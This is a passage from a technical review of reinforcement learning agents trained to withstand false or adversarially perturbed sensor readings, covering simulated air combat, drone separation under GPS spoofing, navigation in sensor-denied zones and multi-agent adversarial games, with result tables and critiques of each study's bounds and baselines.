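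Stacking helps because independent errors partly cancel. The average of eight readings of a stationary object has an error about 2.8 times smaller than that of a single reading. An opponent that moves 4 to 8 metres per step covers 28 to 56 metres between the first and last of eight readings, so the network also has to learn to correct for the opponent's motion.

If every reading is wrong in the same direction, the errors do not cancel. A badly aligned sensor would produce such errors, and an adversary could too. Stacking gives the agent a better estimate when errors are random, while the robustness penalty limits how much the agent's commands change when the estimate is wrong. An agent could use both, but the two studies differ too much in their aircraft, noise and scoring to show which helps more.

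Tasbas and colleagues also trained agents by self-play, in which the opponent is a copy of the agent, updated every 50,000 steps. During training, the opponent chose a random action with probability λ. The trained agents then fought 1,000 times at noise level 10 against an agent trained without self-play.

| Random actions by the training opponent (λ) | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 726 | 99 | 175 |
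| 0.2 | 753 | 102 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 758 | 109 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 574 | 309 | 117 |

The agents trained by self-play won far more fights than they lost at every setting, though their lead was much smaller when the training opponent had acted almost entirely at random. The first three rows differ too little to rank. Both sides trained and fought at the same noise level, so the test shows that the self-play agents were more skilled in noisy conditions, but not that they tolerated noise better.

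### Sensor error in current air-combat research

Most reinforcement learning agents for air combat still train with little or no sensor error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists 22 studies from 2019 to 2025, 11 of which model no radar. The list does not include the 2020 SA-DDPG study. The system that finished second in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, trained with full knowledge of its opponent's state. In several studies of long-range missile combat, the agent always knows where its opponent is and uses radar only to lock on and guide missiles.

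A few studies model sensors more realistically. Bae and colleagues gave their agent a forward-facing radar whose noise grows with distance, and a recurrent network to combine readings over time. Another system from 2023 limits each aircraft's radar to a cone with a range of 20 nautical miles. These studies make sensors weaker or noisier, but they do not use errors chosen to do the most harm.

Pierron and Lahire point out that the performance of military radar is usually classified, a problem that better algorithms cannot solve. Outside researchers therefore have no reliable data for setting the size of the perturbation set that an SA-MDP needs. A limit such as 0.1 on the error in every rescaled reading is a guess, so any guarantee that depends on it may not hold for real radar.

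*ACE*, Greco's master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, likewise lists the assumption of near-perfect state information among the main gaps in this research. It also describes a method by Wang and colleagues that resembles the robustness penalty. They calculate the range of paths an aircraft could follow under bounded disturbances and reward the agent for keeping that range narrow. Where the aircraft might end up is closer to what matters in a fight than the range of its commands, but the calculation needs the opponent's future states, which are not available in real combat.

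The thesis also introduces a benchmark with much more realistic flight dynamics, which tests limited sensing by removing information rather than falsifying it. When Greco removed the opponent's state but kept the distance and relative angles, one agent's average result fell to about half, and its results varied much more between fights. Agents that received only their own flight data did even worse. Under a zero-sum reward, neither agent landed a shot in ten test fights. Under a different reward, the two averaged 2.5 and 4 shots, with a spread about as large as the averages.

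Missing data and false data test different abilities. An agent that relies on accurate data about its opponent's position may make a losing turn if that data is false, a risk that does not arise if the agent never receives the position.

Newer work models particular sensors in more detail. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) compares an interceptor that has a noisy camera covering 60 degrees with one that has an ideal camera, which covers 180 degrees and always detects a target in view. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open simulator for long-range combat with configurable sensors. Researchers could use it to compare defences under the same errors.

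Air-combat papers with "robust" in their titles are often not about sensor errors. *Augmenting the Robustness of Tactical Maneuver Decision-Making* (2025) trains a varied population of agents so that each faces many styles of opponent. *Robust close range air combat maneuver decision making method* uses a recurrent network to recognise the opponent's type of strategy, then switches to a policy trained against that type. Both approaches could make an agent harder to outfly, but neither addresses errors in the opponent's reported position.

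The closest military test of deliberately harmful observation errors used a simulated ground battle. Dabholkar (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, trained an agent to command one side and let an attacker alter its observations of the battlefield. Small changes made the agent perform worse in both an attacking and a defending scenario. The agents had ordinary training without a robustness penalty, so the result shows that agents in military simulations can be vulnerable too, but not how well SA-DDPG would withstand such attacks.

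## Drones and air traffic with falsified position data

Small drones usually find their position by satellite navigation, such as GPS, and many broadcast it so that others can keep clear. In cities, buildings reflect the satellite signals, which can shift the computed position by 10 to 60 metres. An attacker can cause similar errors by transmitting counterfeit signals, which is called spoofing. Both cases fit the SA-MDP well, because the drone's policy acts on a false position while its true position is unaffected by the error.

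Identifying a concrete source of error also gives the perturbation set a physical meaning. A limit of 60 metres comes from measurements in city streets, whereas the aerial-combat study allowed an error of 0.1 in every rescaled reading without basing it on data from a real sensor. But a limit on size doesn't capture when an error occurs, how long it lasts or which readings go wrong together, all of which also depend on the source.

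### Errors tied to a place

The adversary in an SA-MDP can be a fixed part of the environment rather than an attacker, which is why Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) chose the model in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*. Their simulated ground robot had to reach a goal in a 10 × 10 metre maze. Each episode began with a rectangular zone at a random place in the maze. Inside it, the robot's lidar, which measures distances with a laser, had random errors of up to 5 metres. In other tests, the zone turned the camera image black.

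This adversary follows a fixed rule and does not search for the agent's weaknesses, so strictly speaking the agent faces an ordinary partially observable problem. The study still shows what an agent may learn to do when its sensors fail. The table gives the share of successful runs with lidar.

| Agent and training | No zone | Zone of 7 × 7 metres |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no noise | 83.0% | 35.2% |
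| PPO, zones of 3 × 3 metres | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| TD3, no noise | 87.2% | 51.4% |

Training with noise helped PPO in the large zone but made it worse elsewhere. In one set of 100 runs with the large zone, the ordinary PPO agent succeeded 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, often because it stopped moving inside the zone. The agent trained with noise succeeded 49 times and crashed 51 times. Running out of time was penalized as much as crashing, so the agent gained nothing by stopping when it could not see. A designer who prefers a stationary robot to a crashed one has to include that preference in the reward.

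### Avoiding traffic after a curriculum of growing errors

*Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) simulates a drone flying to a fixed destination among moving obstacles. The obstacles broadcast their positions over ADS-B, an aviation system without encryption or authentication. The drone's actions set its heading, how strongly the destination attracts it, and how strongly the obstacles repel it.

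The training method exposes the agent to larger and larger errors:

1. An ordinary DDPG agent learns the task. The program later uses its network to compute false observations.
2. A second agent learns while an adversary contributes 10 per cent of every action.
3. The program computes false observations within a budget ε and adapts the second agent's critic to them.
4. It raises ε by 0.25 and repeats step 3, stopping at ε = 4.

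Step 3 uses the critic's TD errors, which are its Bellman errors on single recorded steps. Training keeps their distribution close to the previous stage's so that the value estimates do not collapse as the attack grows. To compare two samples of equal size, the program sorts both and averages the absolute differences between matching entries. For example, the samples (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.4, 1.2) give (0.1 + 0 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.13.

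One of the baselines is SA-MDP training with convex relaxation and a budget of 4. Two others, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, train against an adversary that interferes with actions, and a meta-learning baseline trains on several attack strengths. The first version of the study reported these average rewards, where less negative is better:

| Agent | Gradient attack, ε = 4 | Gradient attack, ε = 5 | Spoofing |
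|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −52.9 | −50.6 | −71.2 |
| SA-MDP training | −55.7 | −54.4 | −363.1 |
| Meta-learning | −59.0 | −59.9 | −327.8 |
| PR-MDP | −74.3 | −72.5 | −248.0 |
| NR-MDP | −89.0 | −73.2 | −307.1 |
| Curriculum | −49.4 | −47.8 | −60.1 |

Against gradient attacks, SA-MDP training did better than the other three robust baselines. Under spoofing it did worst of all, although the study describes it as more robust than PR-MDP and NR-MDP. Plain DDPG beat all four robust baselines in every column. Under gradient attacks, the curriculum beat DDPG by about 3 points, well within the standard deviations of roughly 10. Five of the six agents scored higher at an attack budget of ε = 5 than at ε = 4. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the attack was probably far from the worst case.

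A later revision measured how often the drone reached its destination within 500 steps while spoofing kept its position estimate wrong in the same direction. The curriculum agent completed nearly all its missions at every traffic density, while DDPG and PR-MDP had limited success. SA-MDP training, NR-MDP and meta-learning failed almost every time. This measure does not count conflicts with obstacles, so a completed mission may still have been unsafe.

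The revision also tested a spoofer that makes the drone appear farther from nearby obstacles than it is. Most agents still reached their destination. The curriculum agent took the fewest steps, and the agent trained with SA-MDP earned a middling reward, higher than that of the NR-MDP agent.

These results are weak evidence against SA-MDP training in general. Panda and colleagues give the baseline's training length as 40 episodes in one place and 100 in another. At no more than 500 steps per episode, that is at most 50,000 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DDPG for 2 million. The budget of 4 is also very large. If it is in the simulator's units of length, it is nearly a third of the 13-unit trip, and an agent that must act similarly across that range can hardly react to its surroundings. The spoofing bias in the first version was only 0.05 units. A constant offset that small should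 hardly keep a competent agent from its goal, so poor training may have contributed to the failures as much as spoofing did.

The evidence for raising the budget gradually is better. Steps of 0.25 gave higher and steadier rewards under spoofing than steps of 1 or 2, and the agent had fewer conflicts after the adaptation than before it. The study also derives a limit on the reward lost to unseen attacks, but the proof assumes that situations with similar TD errors are similar (Lemma 3). Very different situations can produce the same TD errors, so the limit does not hold in general.

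### Keeping drones apart when every position may be wrong

The obstacles in that study follow fixed paths, so only one aircraft makes decisions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) considers drones that all make decisions as they fly along two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross and later merge. Each drone follows its route and can only hold its speed or change it by 2.57 metres per second. It observes itself and up to five others within 500 metres. All of these data come from GPS receivers, so every reading can be wrong at once.

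The error limits are 60 metres in each horizontal coordinate, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. Errors within these limits can hide a near mid-air collision, defined in the study as two drones coming within 100 metres of each other. Each drone can appear up to 85 metres (60 × √2) from its true position, so two drones that seem to be 200 metres apart may be only 30 metres apart if their errors point in opposite directions.

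Zongo and colleagues describe the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the drones lose. At each step, a drone receives the true observation with probability 1 − q and a false one with probability q, the corruption probability. To find the false observation, the adversary treats the critic's value V as a straight-line function near the true state. It then shifts each number i to its limit εᵢ, in the direction that lowers V:

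$$\hat s_i = s_i - \varepsilon_i\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}\right)$$

Suppose V falls by 0.01 for each metre that another drone appears further east and rises by 0.02 for each metre that it appears further north. The adversary reports that drone 60 metres too far east and 60 metres too far south, which lowers V by about 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. Like the fast gradient sign method, the formula needs only one gradient calculation.

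The approximation has second-order accuracy. If L limits how fast the slope of V changes, the estimate of the lowest V differs from the exact minimum by at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2$$

Halving every error limit therefore divides this bound by four. The guarantee requires a smooth V, but the study's critic consists of flat pieces joined at edges, where the slope jumps. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker bound then applies, which falls only in proportion to the error limits. The exception is when the slope is constant throughout the perturbation set, which makes the formula exact.

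Even the observation that exactly minimises V may not be the most harmful one, a weakness shared by the critic attack on PPO. Minimising V tends to make traffic look closer than it is. A drone may be in more danger when traffic looks farther away than it is. This adversary does not search for that error, but Panda and colleagues' second spoofer produces it.

Training starts from a PPO policy trained on true observations. The program freezes a copy of its actor and critic, and the frozen critic produces all the false observations, so the adversary does not adapt as the drones improve. The drones continue to learn with PPO and two penalties. One discourages differences between the action probabilities for true and false observations, much as SA-PPO does. The other keeps the policy close to the frozen copy when observations are true. Without the second penalty, training became unstable, and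 the drones often came too close even with accurate data.

The robust policy had almost no near mid-air collisions at corruption probabilities up to about 35 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the ordinary policy. At 95 per cent, the ordinary policy had roughly 18 per episode and the robust policy about 5. With true observations, the two were about equally safe. The comparison includes no other robust method, so it does not show whether training with this adversary works better than training with random noise.

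### A limit based on how often errors occur

Zongo and colleagues also bound the expected loss of discounted reward:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma}\, Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

Q_max is the largest absolute Q-value, and B is an upper bound on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for the true and the false observation. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to show that one false observation causes a loss of at most Q_max√(2B), then multiplies this bound by q and sums over the discounted steps.

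For a fixed B, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to the corruption probability q. With γ = 0.99, q = 0.35 and B = 0.0002, the loss is at most 0.69 Q_max. This bound is informative because it is below 2 Q_max, which no loss can exceed. Raising B to 0.02 raises the bound to 6.9 Q_max, which is too high to be useful.

The formula closely resembles Theorem 5 and mainly adds the factor q. If every observation is false (q = 1) and Q_max takes its largest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ), the formula gives a limit of 9,900 R_max√(2B) at γ = 0.99. The corrected Theorem 5, combined with Pinsker's inequality, gives 10,000 R_max√(2B) when the divergence is at most B everywhere.

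The size of the errors affects the formula only through B, which has to be re-estimated if the error limits change. A bound based on size would rest on the assumption that each metre of error changes the policy's action probabilities by at most a fixed amount, and would grow with the error. If the probabilities changed in exact proportion to the error, an error of 60 metres on 5 per cent of steps would give the same limit on the loss as an error of 3 metres on every step. A bound with q is therefore better suited to signals that fail occasionally but badly, and a bound based on size to a sensor that is always slightly off.

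The average B has to cover the states that the drones reach under attack, which may differ from those they visit with true observations. The proof is also limited to the decisions of one drone. If its neighbours also act on false data, the formula does not include the loss caused by the change in their behaviour.

### Several agents, each with its own adversary

Han and colleagues address that situation with the state-adversarial Markov game, in which each agent has its own adversary. The agents share a reward but may receive different false observations of the same state. If the adversaries followed fixed rules, this would be a standard problem of partial observation, as it is with a single agent.

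A game with two agents, two states and two actions shows what goes wrong when the adversaries can choose the worst reports. In S1 the agents earn a point if they choose the same action, and they then move to S2. In S2 they earn a point if they choose different actions, and they stay there. Otherwise they earn nothing, staying in S1 or returning to it from S2. The adversaries may report either state. With γ = 0.99, the policies have these values:

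| Joint policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, true observations | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, worst adversaries | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always choose the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| One agent tosses a coin | 50 | 50 |

To earn 100 from S2, the agents must always choose different actions, whatever they observe. They then earn nothing from S1, so no joint policy is best from both states. This is the same problem as in the three-state world, but here deceiving one agent can be enough. If the first agent always takes the same action and the second matches it only when it observes S1, the adversaries need to mislead only the second.

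Game theory usually replaces a single best policy with a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Han and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium may not exist either if the agents' and adversaries' policies must be in equilibrium from every state. An equilibrium exists for each state considered separately, but the equilibrium for one state may require a different response to the same observation than the equilibrium for another.

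Their substitute is the robust agent policy, which has the highest worst-case value averaged over the starting states. Such a policy always exists in a finite game. If the game always starts in S2, the robust policy is for the agents to choose different actions and earn 100. If it always starts in S1, they do best by always choosing the same action, for a value of 50.25.

Han and colleagues also trained neural networks for this objective, giving each agent an adversary that learned at the same time. In one simulated task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Under trained adversaries, their method scored −401, compared with −516 for the best of three standard methods. These adversaries had learned alongside the method's agents, so a new adversary trained against the finished agents might do more harm.

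### What the simulators leave out

All results in these four studies come from simulation. Han and colleagues' agents are points in a two-dimensional world, and Panda and colleagues' obstacles repeat set paths. Zongo and colleagues use an air-traffic simulator, with speeds based on an Amazon delivery drone and error sizes taken from measurements in cities. But they treat each drone as a moving point and generate the errors with a formula.

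Their simulated errors are also less persistent than those in a real spoofing attack. A skilled spoofer first matches the genuine signal, takes over the receiver and then moves the reported position away slowly enough for the motion to look plausible. The simulation instead corrupts each step independently. At a corruption probability of 35 per cent, the chance that ten given steps in a row are all corrupted is about 1 in 36,000, so the drones almost never face sustained deception. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. Their simulator also delivers every broadcast on time, whereas real broadcasts can arrive late or not at all.
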